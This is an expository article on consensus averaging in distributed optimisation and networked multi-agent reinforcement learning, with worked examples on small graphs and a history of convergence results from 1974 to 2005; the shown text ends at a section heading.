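# Consensus averaging in distributed optimisation and multi-agent learning

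## Averaging with neighbours, and the learning problems that use it

Consensus averaging is a method by which a network of computers, sensors or robots works out an average without a central machine. Each of n agents starts with a number or a vector. At every step it sends its current value to its neighbours in the network, and replaces that value with a weighted average of its own and the ones that came in. If the network hangs together and the weights are suitable, all the values approach a common one, and under a further condition on the weights the common value is exactly the average of the starting values. The method is rarely an end in itself. Engineers and machine-learning researchers build it into larger procedures, such as fitting one model to data that sit in many places, or training several learners that act in a shared environment. (Databases and blockchains use the word "consensus"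 for a different problem, in which machines must settle on one discrete value, such as the next transaction, although some of them may crash or send false messages.)

A central server could compute the same average in one round. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat list the drawbacks in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*. All traffic passes through one machine, so its bandwidth has to grow with n, and if it fails, the whole network fails. If the devices use low-power radios with a short range, there may be no machine within range of all of them. Letting every agent communicate with every other removes the need for a server, but the number of messages per step grows with the square of n. In consensus averaging, each agent communicates only with its neighbours, and information from more distant agents reaches it through them over several steps.

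### The graph and the mixing matrix

The communication network is represented by a graph whose nodes are the agents and whose links are the channels between them. Links in an undirected graph carry messages both ways, while in a directed graph agent i may be able to send to agent j but not receive from it, as happens when two radios transmit at different power. An undirected graph is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of agents. A directed graph is strongly connected if every agent can reach every other by following links in their permitted direction. An agent's degree is the number of its neighbours, not counting itself.

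Write x_i(k) for the value agent i holds after k steps, and w_ij for the weight it gives to agent j's value. Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, state the update as

x_i(k+1) = w_ii x_i(k) + Σ_j w_ij x_j(k),

where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. Stacking the n values into one vector x(k) and the weights into one table, the mixing matrix W, shortens this to x(k+1) = W x(k). The entry w_ij is zero wherever j cannot send to i, so the pattern of zeros in W is a picture of the graph.

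W is row-stochastic if its entries are non-negative and every row sums to one. Each new value is then a weighted average of the old values, so it cannot fall outside their range, and if all agents already agree, their values do not change. W is doubly stochastic if every column also sums to one. Column j holds the weights on agent j's value, so this condition gives every agent's value the same total weight and keeps the sum of the values constant.

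The difference matters in practice because the most natural rule, in which each agent takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values, is only row-stochastic. Under this rule, four agents in a line who start at (8, 0, 0, 0) come to agree on 1.6, although the true average is 2. Agents in the middle of the line have more neighbours than those at the ends, so their starting values count for more. If the 8 had started one place further in, the agents would have agreed on 2.4.

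Lazy Metropolis weights avoid the bias and need no knowledge of the wider network. Two neighbours i and j, with degrees d_i and d_j, each give the other the weight

1 / (2 max(d_i, d_j)),

and each agent keeps whatever is left over for its own value. Since i and j use the same number, W is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix whose rows sum to one has columns that do so too. *On the Optimal Communication Weights in Distributed Optimization Algorithms* (2024) credits this variant to Alex Olshevsky, who used it in *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs and Implications for Decentralized Optimization* (2014). The ordinary Metropolis weights share the practical advantage: as *A Survey of Distributed Optimization Methods for Multi-Robot Systems* (2021) points out, a robot can work out its own after a single exchange with its neighbours. Finding the fastest possible weights takes a computer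 that knows the whole graph.

"Lazy" refers to the factor of 2, which ensures that every agent puts at least half its weight on its own value. Without it, two agents joined by one link would each give the other a weight of one. They would swap values forever and never agree, even though the graph is connected and the weight matrix is doubly stochastic.

### Four agents on a path

Take four agents in a row, each linked to the next. The end agents have degree 1 and the middle agents degree 2, so the larger degree on every link is 2 and every link gets the weight 1/4. The mixing matrix is

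```
3/4  1/4   0    0
1/4  1/2  1/4   0
 0   1/4  1/2  1/4
 0    0   1/4  3/4
```

The agents start at (8, 0, 0, 0). At the first step, agent 1 adds three quarters of its own 8 to a quarter of agent 2's 0, which gives 6. Agent 2 takes a quarter of the 8 and moves to 2. Agents 3 and 4 average only zeros, so they stay at 0. At the second step, agent 1 moves to 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 2 = 5, agent 2 to 1/4 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 2.5, and agent 3 to 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. Agent 4 still holds 0 because it is three links from agent 1, whose initial value can't affect it in fewer than three steps, whatever the weights.

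| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Distance from (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 4.375 | 2.625 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 2.14 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 0.22 |

Every row adds up to 8, and so the only value on which the agents can all agree is 2.

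The distance in the last column is multiplied by 0.71 at the first step, 0.80 at the second and 0.84 at the third. This factor settles at 0.854, which is λ, the second-largest singular value of W. (The largest is always 1 for a doubly stochastic matrix and corresponds to the average, which does not change. For lazy Metropolis weights, the singular values are the eigenvalues.) The starting disagreement is a mixture of patterns, each of which fades at its own rate. On the path, the patterns are multiplied by 0.854, 0.5 and 0.146 at each step, so the slowest soon dominates. That pattern is high at one end of the line and low at the other, and it fades slowest because the difference has to even out across the whole line.

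Nedić and colleagues show that, for any doubly stochastic W, the distance after k steps is at most λᵏ times the initial distance. The spectral gap is 1 − λ, and a larger gap means faster averaging. The comparison below uses the same four agents on three graphs, all with lazy Metropolis weights.

| Graph | Links | Weight on each link | λ | Spectral gap | Steps to cut the error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
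| Path | 3 | 1/4 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 44 |
| Ring | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Complete graph | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 7 |

The step counts, calculated from λ, are sufficient from any starting point; from (8, 0, 0, 0), the path actually needs 42. Adding one link to close the path into a ring gives most of the reduction in steps. The complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other, saves three more steps but adds two links. Total traffic therefore rises slightly, from 80 messages for the ring to 84, if each link carries one message each way per step.

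The number of steps depends on the weights as well as the graph. On the complete graph, an agent could take the plain average of all four values and finish in one step. It needs seven only because the lazy rule makes it keep half of its old value each time. The definition of degree also matters. Nedić and colleagues count an agent as its own neighbour, which raises every degree by one. The path then has weights of 1/6 and a λ of 0.902, and needs 68 steps instead of 44. For large networks, the more important question is how the number of steps grows with the number of agents.

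### Minimising a sum of private objectives

In distributed optimisation each agent i has a private objective f_i(x), a function that only it can evaluate. Typically f_i(x) is the error that a model with parameters x makes on agent i's own data. The agents look for a single x that minimises the average

f(x) = (1/n) (f_1(x) + … + f_n(x)).

Plain averaging is a special case of minimising the sum of the agents' functions f_i, as Olshevsky noted in 2014. If agent i holds the number a_i and f_i(x) = (x − a_i)², the sum is minimised at the average of the a_i. If f_i(x) = |x − a_i|, it is minimised at the median. For the numbers 8, 0, 0, 0, the average is 2 and the median is 0.

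A single machine that knew all of f would move x downhill in small steps. Where f has a kink, as |x| does at zero, there is no unique slope, and the subgradient takes its place. For a convex function h, one that curves upwards or runs straight but never bends down, a subgradient at x is any g with

h(y) ≥ h(x) + g (y − x) for every y.

In other words, the straight line through the point with slope g never rises above the function. At the kink of |x| every g from −1 to 1 qualifies. The subgradient method repeats

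x(k+1) = x(k) − α(k) g(k),

where g(k) is a subgradient at x(k) and α(k) > 0 is the step size. (For vectors, the product g (y − x) becomes an inner product.)

A subgradient need not shrink near the minimum as an ordinary gradient does, so a constant step size can prevent convergence. For example, subgradient descent on |x| from x = 0.1 with a constant step size of 0.3 alternates between −0.2 and 0.1 forever. The usual remedy is to decrease the step sizes slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that x can still travel any distance, but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. If the number of steps T is fixed beforehand, a constant step size of 1/√T also works, and the average of the points visited then has an objective value within a constant times 1/√T of the minimum.

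No agent can run this method on f, because each can compute subgradients only of its own f_i. Suppose the objectives are the squared ones with the numbers 8, 0, 0, 0, and all four agents are at x = 0. The slope of f there is −4, so x should increase. But agents 2, 3 and 4 each compute a slope of 0, since x = 0 minimises their own objectives, and left alone they would never move. Agent 1 computes a slope of −16 and, left alone, would keep moving until it reached 8. No agent has the slope of f, but it is the average of their four slopes, and agents on a path can compute averages.

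Olshevsky (2016), in *Fast Algorithms for Distributed Optimization and Hypothesis Testing*, explains that agents using the distributed subgradient method cannot descend directly on the average function, so they run their local gradients through an averaging scheme. On the path, running that scheme to the end before each gradient step would take about 44 rounds of messages, while the distributed subgradient method uses one round per step.

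### Reinforcement learning with private rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard textbook. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. The process then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner must find a policy that earns a high discounted total reward without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand.

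The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total from state s onwards under a given policy. It has to be consistent from one step to the next: the value of s must equal the expected reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, uses violations of this rule as its signal. After each move the learner computes the TD error

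δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

and corrects its estimate by V(s) ← V(s) + α δ, where α is again a step size. If the current estimates are V(s) = 10 and V(s′) = 12, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, then δ = 1 + 10.8 − 10 = 1.8, and a step size of 0.1 raises V(s) to 10.18.

TD learning evaluates a policy but does not improve it. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total when the learner takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Q-learning estimates it for the best possible policy, with the update

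Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

in which the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learner then picks the action with the highest Q in each state. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge.

A table with one entry for every state and action soon becomes too large, especially with several agents, because it needs an entry for every combination of their actions. With five actions each, four agents have 625 joint actions in every state, and ten agents have nearly ten million. Linear function approximation replaces the table with a short parameter vector ω. A fixed list of features φ(s) describes each state, the estimate of V(s) is the inner product of φ(s) and ω, and the TD update becomes ω ← ω + α δ φ(s). This form is convenient for averaging because, if several agents use the same features, the average of their parameter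 vectors represents exactly the average of their value estimates, which is not true of neural networks.

Actor-critic methods divide the work between two parts. The critic estimates values by TD learning, and the actor adjusts the parameters θ of the policy with the critic's help. They rest on the policy gradient theorem, which Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give in this form: the gradient of the long-term reward with respect to θ is the expected value of

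Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s).

The second factor is the direction in which θ must move to make action a more likely in state s, and Q(s, a) sets how far. In practice the actor usually replaces Q by the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which an action beats the policy's own average, and updates

θ ← θ + β A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s).

The actor's step size β shrinks faster than the critic's, so the critic always evaluates a policy that is almost fixed. Some multi-agent methods drop the discount factor and maximise the average reward per step. The TD error for Q is then r − μ + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where μ is a running estimate of that average.

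*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) defines the networked multi-agent MDP, in which n agents share one environment and their combined actions determine what happens next. Each agent observes the state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. The aim is to find a joint policy that maximises the long-run average of all the agents' rewards.

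Private rewards can lead agents away from this aim. Suppose that one joint action gives the four agents rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 at every step, while another gives each of them 3. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of a constant reward is ten times its size. Agent 1, learning from its own reward, values the first action at 80 and the second at 30, so it prefers the first. Averaged over the team, the values are 20 and 30, so the second is better. The other three agents prefer the second, but they value the first at 0 and so overestimate the difference as 30 instead of 10.

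As with the gradients, the agents are missing an average. If all agents hold the same estimate V, agent i computes the TD error r_i + γ V(s′) − V(s). All agents share the last two terms, so the average of the n errors is the error a central learner would compute from the average reward. The actor also depends on the other agents' rewards. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2018 that the gradient for agent i's policy needs only that agent's own factor ∇ log π, multiplied by the Q-function of the whole team. Agent i can compute its own factor alone, but it needs the others' rewards to estimate the Q-function.

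They solved this by averaging the critics and keeping the rewards private. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how each agent computes its local TD error, updates its own critic, and then replaces the critic's parameters with a weighted average over its neighbours. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) uses the term "networked agents" for this combination of consensus averaging and actor-critic updates. The mixing matrix W determines how far the agents learn together. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) observes that every agent learns alone if W is the identity matrix. If all the entries of W are 1/n, the agents all use the same critic and in effect learn centrally.

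A subgradient step reduces an objective, or at least brings x closer to its minimum, but the TD update is not the gradient of any well-defined objective, as Zhang and colleagues stress. An agent that averages TD updates with its neighbours is therefore not solving a distributed optimisation problem, and the convergence proofs from that field do not carry over. Zhang and colleagues instead used the theory of stochastic approximation, which deals with noisy iterations whose step sizes shrink towards zero.

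## When averaging leads to agreement, 1974 to 2005

### Pooling opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the averaging iteration in 1974 as a model of how experts might settle a disagreement. Each expert starts with a probability distribution for some unknown quantity, and nobody gathers new evidence. In every round, each expert adopts a weighted average of everyone's distributions, where the weight w_ij expresses how much expert i trusts expert j. The weights stay the same from round to round, so the model is x(k+1) = W x(k) with a fixed row-stochastic W. John French and Frank Harary had studied forerunners of this model in the 1950s.

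After k rounds, expert i's opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and entry (i, j) of the matrix power Wᵏ is the weight on expert j's starting opinion. The experts end up agreeing, whatever their starting opinions, exactly when some power of W has a column without zeros. Such a column means that, after that many rounds, every expert's opinion gives some weight to the same expert's starting opinion. A strongly connected graph is enough for this if at least one expert gives some weight to their own opinion in each round.

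The words "at the same moment" matter. Suppose the first of three experts splits all their weight equally between the other two, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. They reach agreement, although none of them gives any weight to their own view. If the third copies the first instead, agreement fails. The first expert adopts the average view of the other two while they adopt the first expert's, and in the next round they swap back. An opinion can return to its owner only after an even number of rounds, so the two sides keep swapping views and never average them.

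The value on which the experts agree follows from a conserved quantity. Let π_1, …, π_n be non-negative numbers that add up to one and satisfy

π_j = Σ_i π_i w_ij for every j.

This list is the stationary distribution of W. Multiplying each expert's update by π_i and adding up gives

Σ_i π_i x_i(k+1) = Σ_i Σ_j π_i w_ij x_j(k) = Σ_j π_j x_j(k),

so the average weighted by π never changes. When everyone holds the same value c, that average is c, and therefore c = Σ_j π_j x_j(0). For the three experts who do agree, π is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which gives the third expert half as much influence as each of the others. For the four agents on a path who take plain averages, π is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), which is why an 8 at the end of the line led to 1.6 and an 8 one place further in led to 2.4. If W is doubly stochastic, π_j = 1/n satisfies the equation because every column sums to one, and the experts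 agree on the plain average.

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that if everyone starts with an independent, unbiased but noisy estimate of the truth, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows only if the largest share of influence, π_j, shrinks to zero. If even one expert keeps a fixed share, the consensus remains noisy however large the group becomes.

### Processors without a common clock

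DeGroot's model assumes that experts communicate in rounds and that no message arrives late, but messages between computers on a network can be delayed. In *Distributed Optimization Algorithms with Communications*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983) objected that a synchronous algorithm requires every processor to send its latest result to all the others at every step, and that the longest delay between any two processors limits the speed of the whole algorithm. They also considered full synchronisation unrealistic for human organisations. They regarded a firm as a distributed algorithm run by cooperating decision-makers of limited rationality, and asked how often its divisions must report to one another. They concluded that the frequency should depend on how strongly one division's decisions affect another's costs.

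Waiting can slow machines down too. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *Parallel and Distributed Iterative Algorithms*, considered p processors that each send messages to d others, with exponentially distributed delays. If every processor waits for the slowest message in each round, K rounds take time of order K log(pd). If each processor waits only for the messages it needs, the time is of order log p + K log d. With 1,000 processors and d = 4, a long computation takes about six times as long with the global wait. Their intended uses included sensor networks, message routing in data networks, and numerical problems too large for one processor.

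John Tsitsiklis pursued these questions in a doctoral thesis under Michael Athans, *Problems in decentralized decision making and computation* (1985). The journal version of the theory, which goes back to a submission of February 1984, is Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986), *Distributed Asynchronous Deterministic and Stochastic Gradient Optimization Algorithms*. In their model, processor i updates its value by

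x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij(k) x_j(t_ij(k)) + γ_i(k) s_i(k).

Here t_ij(k) is the time when processor j sent the message that reaches i at time k, so x_j(t_ij(k)) may be out of date. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, and w_ij(k) is zero whenever no message from j comes in. The last term is a step size times the result of processor i's own computation, such as a gradient step. Processors may compute at different speeds or be idle. The index k numbers the events for the analysis, and the processors do not need it.

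Without the last term, this is averaging over a network whose links change and whose messages arrive late. Tsitsiklis and colleagues assume a bound on the delays and on the time between messages on every link that stays in use. They also assume a positive lower bound on the weights of incoming messages and on the weight a computing processor gives to its own value. Under these conditions, if all processors stop computing but keep exchanging messages, their values approach a common limit geometrically, with disagreement at most a constant times dᵏ for some d below one. Every earlier computation also keeps at least a fixed share of influence on that limit. Tsitsiklis and colleagues can therefore treat the whole system as a single processor. They define y(k) as the value all processors would agree on if computation stopped at time k, and show that y(k) changes almost as it would under an ordinary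 gradient method.

Delays are a minor complication. One can add a fictitious agent for each step a message spends in transit, and this agent only holds the message and passes it on. The enlarged network has no delays, so the proof for networks without delays applies to it.

### The theorem for changing networks

Nedić and colleagues give the standard modern statement, in which the mixing matrix W(k) may be different at every step. It has three conditions:

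- Every agent always gives its own value a positive weight.
- No positive weight is smaller than some fixed number α > 0. (This α has nothing to do with a step size.)
- The network is B-connected, or B-strongly connected if the links are one-way.

All the values then converge geometrically to a common value, which is the average of the starting values if every W(k) is doubly stochastic. B-connectivity is slightly more permissive than the 1986 assumption because a link may disappear for a long time, as long as the other links that appear within each block of B steps still connect the agents.

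The proof starts by tracking, for any agent i, the set of agents whose current values depend on i's starting value. At first the set contains only i. Since every agent keeps some weight on its own value, no agent leaves the set. While some agents are still outside, B-connectivity guarantees a link from the set to the outside at some point in each block of B steps, so at least one agent joins per block. After n blocks, or nB steps, the set contains every agent.

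The share of agent i's starting value in agent j's value after nB steps is entry (j, i) of the product of the nB mixing matrices. At least one route leads from i to j, on which the value crosses a link in some steps and stays where it is in others. The share that travels along this route is a product of nB weights, each at least α, so it is at least α^(nB). Other routes can only add to it. On the four-agent path with lazy Metropolis weights, for instance, the only three-step route from agent 1 to agent 4 crosses three links of weight 1/4, so agent 4 holds 8/64 = 0.125 after three steps.

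Now write β for α^(nB), and let M and m be the largest and smallest values at the start. After nB steps, every agent's value is a weighted average of the starting values in which each of them has a weight of at least β. The highest value such an average can take puts β on m and everything else on M, and the lowest does the reverse:

βM + (1 − β)m ≤ new value ≤ (1 − β)M + βm.

Subtracting the left-hand side from the right-hand side shows that the new spread, the difference between the largest and smallest values, is at most (1 − 2β)(M − m). Every further nB steps multiply the spread by at most 1 − 2α^(nB), so it goes to zero geometrically. Each average lies within the range of the values that go into it, so the range shrinks to a single number. If the matrices are doubly stochastic, the sum of the values stays constant, so that number is the average of the initial values.

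Each condition excludes a way of failing. The self-weights rule out the endless swapping between two agents that lazy Metropolis weights also prevent.

Without the floor α, the weights can shrink too fast for the agents to agree. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1, and each gives the other the weight 1/(2(k+1)²) at step k, starting with 1/8, 1/18 and 1/32. Each exchange multiplies their difference by 1 − 1/(k+1)². The product of these factors is exactly 1/2, so the agents approach 1/4 and 3/4, although they communicate at every step and put most of their weight on their own values. The floor is sufficient but not necessary for agreement. With the slower decline 1/(2(k+1)), the difference after k steps is 1/(k+1), which tends to 0.

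B-connectivity excludes networks that take longer and longer to connect all their agents. For example, suppose three agents hold 0, 0 and 1, and all weights are 1/2. Agent 2 receives agent 3's value for one step and moves halfway towards it, to 0.5. The two then exchange values, and both move to 0.75. Agent 2 then receives agent 1's value and moves halfway towards it, to 0.375, and an exchange takes both to 0.1875. The gap between agents 1 and 3 is now 0.5625. Agent 2 receives for two steps before each exchange in the second round, three in the third, and so on. It eventually gets so close to the other agent before each exchange that the exchange hardly changes the other agent's value. The gap between agents 1 and 3 therefore tends to about 0.33, and agent 2 keeps moving back and forth between them. Every round connects all three agents in both directions, but the rounds keep getting longer,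 so no fixed B satisfies the condition.

Long pauses alone do not cause the failure. Tsitsiklis and colleagues had also obtained agreement when the time between messages grows without limit at a polynomial rate, provided the number of messages in each lengthening interval stays bounded. This condition rules out agent 2's ever longer approaches.

### Flocks and joint connectivity

Work in physics revived interest in the subject. In 1995 Tamás Vicsek and colleagues simulated particles moving in a plane at the same speed. At every step each particle turns to the average direction of all particles within a fixed radius, itself included, plus some noise. The particles came to move in the same direction even though none led and each one's neighbours kept changing. The model is a special case of one Craig Reynolds had devised for animating flocks and schools of fish.

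Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, set out to explain what the simulations showed. They left out the noise and treated headings as ordinary numbers, so that an agent with d neighbours takes the plain average of d + 1 headings. This makes the model linear, but it is a fair approximation only while the headings are numerically close. Two agents with headings of 10° and 350° are moving in nearly the same direction, but the plain average would turn both to 180°.

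Their main theorem assumes that time divides into consecutive intervals of bounded length and that the graphs within each interval are jointly connected, meaning that their links together form a connected graph. All headings then converge to a common one, even if no single graph is connected. The proof uses a 1963 result by Jacob Wolfowitz. A row-stochastic matrix is ergodic if its powers approach a matrix whose rows are all equal. Wolfowitz showed that if every finite product of matrices from a finite set is ergodic, every infinite product of them also approaches a matrix with equal rows. The result applies because there are only finitely many graphs on n agents, and only finitely many sequences of them fit into an interval of bounded length.

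The same conclusion follows from the theorem for B-connected networks, because a plain average always includes the agent's own heading and every weight in it is at least 1/n. The advance was to connect the mathematics to a question about flocks, and the answer is conditional. Which particles are neighbours depends on where they fly, but Jadbabaie and colleagues deliberately left this dependence out and allowed any sequence of graphs. Their theorem therefore does not show that a flock stays together often enough to align. They also proved a version with a leader, an extra agent that keeps a fixed heading. If the followers are linked to the leader often enough, directly or through one another, they all take up its heading.

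A simpler proof would use a Lyapunov function, a measure of disagreement that falls at every step whichever graph is in use. The usual candidates are quadratic, such as the sum of squared distances from the mean, but that sum can rise under plain averaging. For example, suppose two linked hubs each have five other neighbours. The hubs start at 1 and −1, and the other ten agents start at 0. After one step, both hubs hold 0, five of the other agents hold 0.5 and five hold −0.5. The spread has halved from 2 to 1, but the sum of squares has grown from 2 to 2.5.

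Giving the hubs a larger weight in the sum makes the measure work for this graph. Every connected graph has a suitable quadratic measure, in which an agent with d neighbours has weight d + 1. But a flock's graph changes over time, so a hub may later be at the edge. Jadbabaie and colleagues found that for ten agents no single quadratic measure works for all connected graphs. They could not construct a simple example by hand, so they showed this numerically with semidefinite programming. They only needed to check the graphs with nine or ten links.

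Different weights remove this obstacle. Jadbabaie and colleagues also analysed a rule in which each agent gives every neighbour the weight 1/g, where g is larger than the number of agents n, and gives itself the remaining weight. The mixing matrices are then symmetric, the mean stays fixed, and the sum of squared distances from it never increases. However, the rule requires every agent to know an upper bound on n.

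### Algebraic connectivity, balance and delay

Olfati-Saber and Murray approached the problem from control theory in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). Their agents move continuously instead of in steps:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j (x_j − x_i),

where the sum runs over the neighbours of i. The matrix behind this equation is the graph Laplacian, which has the agents' degrees on the diagonal and −1 for every link. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0 and belongs to the state of agreement. The second-smallest is the algebraic connectivity, or Fiedler eigenvalue. It is positive exactly when the graph is connected, and the disagreement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−at), where a is the algebraic connectivity.

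In discrete time, this number is closely related to the spectral gap. If every link has the same weight w, the mixing matrix is the identity minus w times the Laplacian. The spectral gap is then w times the algebraic connectivity, as long as w is small enough. The path of four agents has an algebraic connectivity of 0.586, so link weights of 1/4 give the gap of 0.146.

Olfati-Saber and Murray identified balance as the property that preserves the average when links are one-way. A directed graph is balanced if, for every agent, the total weight on its incoming links equals the total on its outgoing links. The sum of all the values then stays constant, because each agent's value is added and subtracted with equal total weight in the sum of the rates of change. A ring in which each agent sends only to the next is balanced, although no link runs both ways. On a fixed directed network, this continuous-time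 rule yields the exact average from every starting point if and only if the network is strongly connected and balanced. Balance therefore preserves the average in continuous time, as column sums of one do in discrete time. It also supplies the Lyapunov function that plain averaging lacks. The sum of squared distances from the average falls on every strongly connected, balanced graph, so the agents still converge to the average when the network switches among such graphs.

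They then supposed that all information is late by the same time τ. Each agent reacts to the difference between a neighbour's value and its own, both as they were τ ago. On an undirected connected network the agents still reach the average if and only if

τ < π / (2 × the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian),

where π is the number 3.14159…, not a stationary distribution. Beyond this limit they overcorrect, and the oscillations do not die out.

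| Four agents on a | Algebraic connectivity | Largest eigenvalue | Delay limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.586 | 3.414 | 0.46 |
| Ring | 2 | 4 | 0.39 |
| Complete graph | 4 | 4 | 0.39 |

Extra links never slow the continuous process, but they can make it more sensitive to delay. This trade-off between speed and tolerance of delay is sharper in larger networks with a hub. A star of 100 agents, with one hub linked to the other 99, has an algebraic connectivity of 1, about 250 times that of a ring of 100. Its largest eigenvalue is 100, compared with 4 for the ring, so it tolerates only a twenty-fifth of the delay that the ring does.

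In the asynchronous model of Tsitsiklis and colleagues, by contrast, any bounded delay is harmless, because each processor averages old messages with its own current value. Its new value therefore always stays within the range of recent values and cannot overshoot. An agent can overshoot if it instead corrects its current value according to how far it was from its neighbours some time ago.

### One agent that can reach all the others

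Many practical links are one-way. A leading vehicle may be the only one with a transmitter, and a robot may see another that does not see it. To reach agreement, such a group needs only a rooted spanning tree, a set of links along which one agent, the root, can reach all the others. This is a weaker condition than strong connectivity. For example, if agent 1 sends to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3 and agent 3 to agent 4, and no agent sends back, all four come to agree on agent 1's value.

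Luc Moreau and, independently, Wei Ren and Randal Beard published this condition for changing networks in 2005. Using Wolfowitz's theorem, as Jadbabaie and colleagues had, Ren and Beard showed that the values converge to a common one if the union of the links contains a rooted spanning tree within each of a series of bounded intervals. If the union of all links after some moment contains no such tree, agreement is impossible. A rooted tree needs only half the messages of a tree of two-way links, but if the root is faulty, the whole group follows it. In 1986, Tsitsiklis and colleagues had similarly required a path from every computing processor to all the others, and one computing processor was enough. DeGroot's column without zeros reflects the same idea, since it belongs to an agent whose value reaches everybody.

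Moreau's proof, which he had set out in the preprint *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems* (2003), uses no eigenvalues. Its Lyapunov function is the smallest convex region that contains all the agents' values. This region can never grow if each agent moves to a point strictly inside the region spanned by its own value and its neighbours' values. The update need not be linear, so the argument also covers coupled oscillators and Vicsek's original rule for directions, as long as all the angles lie within the same half-circle.

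For one-way links, Moreau showed that a bound on the intervals is both necessary and sufficient for convergence at a rate that does not depend on the starting time. Without such a bound, for any T there is a stretch of T steps in which no agent can reach all the others. During that stretch, there are two separate groups, neither of which receives anything from outside itself. If all members of one group start the stretch at 0 and all members of the other start at 1, both groups keep their values for T steps.

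For two-way links, no bound is necessary. It is enough that, at every moment, the links still to come form a connected graph, however long they take to do so. This settles a question that Jadbabaie and colleagues had left open, whether their intervals could have gaps between them. One-way links differ because one agent can approach another without pulling it closer, as agent 2 did with agent 3 in the example with ever longer rounds. On a two-way link whose weights have a positive lower bound, the first contact across a gap moves both sides by at least a fixed fraction of the gap, however long the pause before it. Without the one-way messages, each exchange in that example would halve the gap between agents 1 and 3, and the group would agree quickly. The example illustrates Moreau's point that additional communication can destroy convergence.

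*Stability of leaderless multi-agent systems. Extension of a result by Moreau* later extended Moreau's theorem to allow arbitrary bounded delays and relaxed the requirement that the regions be convex.

### How loose the bound is

These theorems show whether the agents agree, but the proof for B-connected networks gives a very poor estimate of how fast. For example, ten agents might be on a fixed path where each link has weight 1/3 and each agent gives itself the remaining weight. The smallest positive weight is then 1/3 and B is 1, so α^(nB) is 1/3¹⁰, or 1/59,049. The proof guarantees only that every ten steps multiply the spread by at most 1 − 2/59,049. At that rate, halving the spread takes about 200,000 steps. The second-largest eigenvalue of the mixing matrix gives the true long-run figure, which is about 21 steps. For 20 agents, the bound is about 24 billion steps and the true figure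 is 84.

The bound is loose largely because the proof counts only one route between each pair of agents. After ten steps, the smallest entry in the matrix product is twelve times as large as the proof assumes, and most entries are far larger than the smallest. The proof then uses the same pessimistic figure for every further block of ten steps, although after 100 steps every agent's starting value has a weight of at least 9% in every other agent's value. Nedić and colleagues note that the early bounds on the time to reach the average were all exponential in the number of agents.

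With one-way links, the time to reach agreement can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose that, in a network of 10 agents, agent 10 never changes its value, and at each step every other agent i takes the average of its own value, agent i+1's and agent 1's (agent 1 counts itself twice). Agent 10's value reaches agent 1 only by passing through every agent in between, and agent 1's old value dilutes it at every stage. The distance from agreement takes more than 1,000 steps to halve, and with 20 agents it takes more than a million. This network has the same n, B and α as the path, so no bound that depends only on those three numbers can be close to the actual time for both networks.

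## How fast averaging converges on different networks, 2003 to 2014

### From the spectral gap to a number of steps

A realistic estimate of the speed has to use the weights themselves. Suppose W is fixed and doubly stochastic, and let e(k) be the list of the agents' deviations from the average after k steps. The average never changes, so e(k+1) = W e(k), and the deviations always add up to zero. W multiplies the length of any such list by at most λ, which is why the distance from the average after k steps is at most λᵏ times the initial distance. It has fallen to a fraction ε or less once

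k ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(1/λ).

Since ln(1/λ) is never smaller than 1 − λ, ln(1/ε) / (1 − λ) steps are always enough. For the path of four agents, this simpler formula gives 48 steps for a thousandfold reduction, compared with 44 from the exact one. On any given network, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes the same number of extra steps. The spectral gap, 1 − λ, varies between networks, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

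### Random walkers and the scaling of the gap

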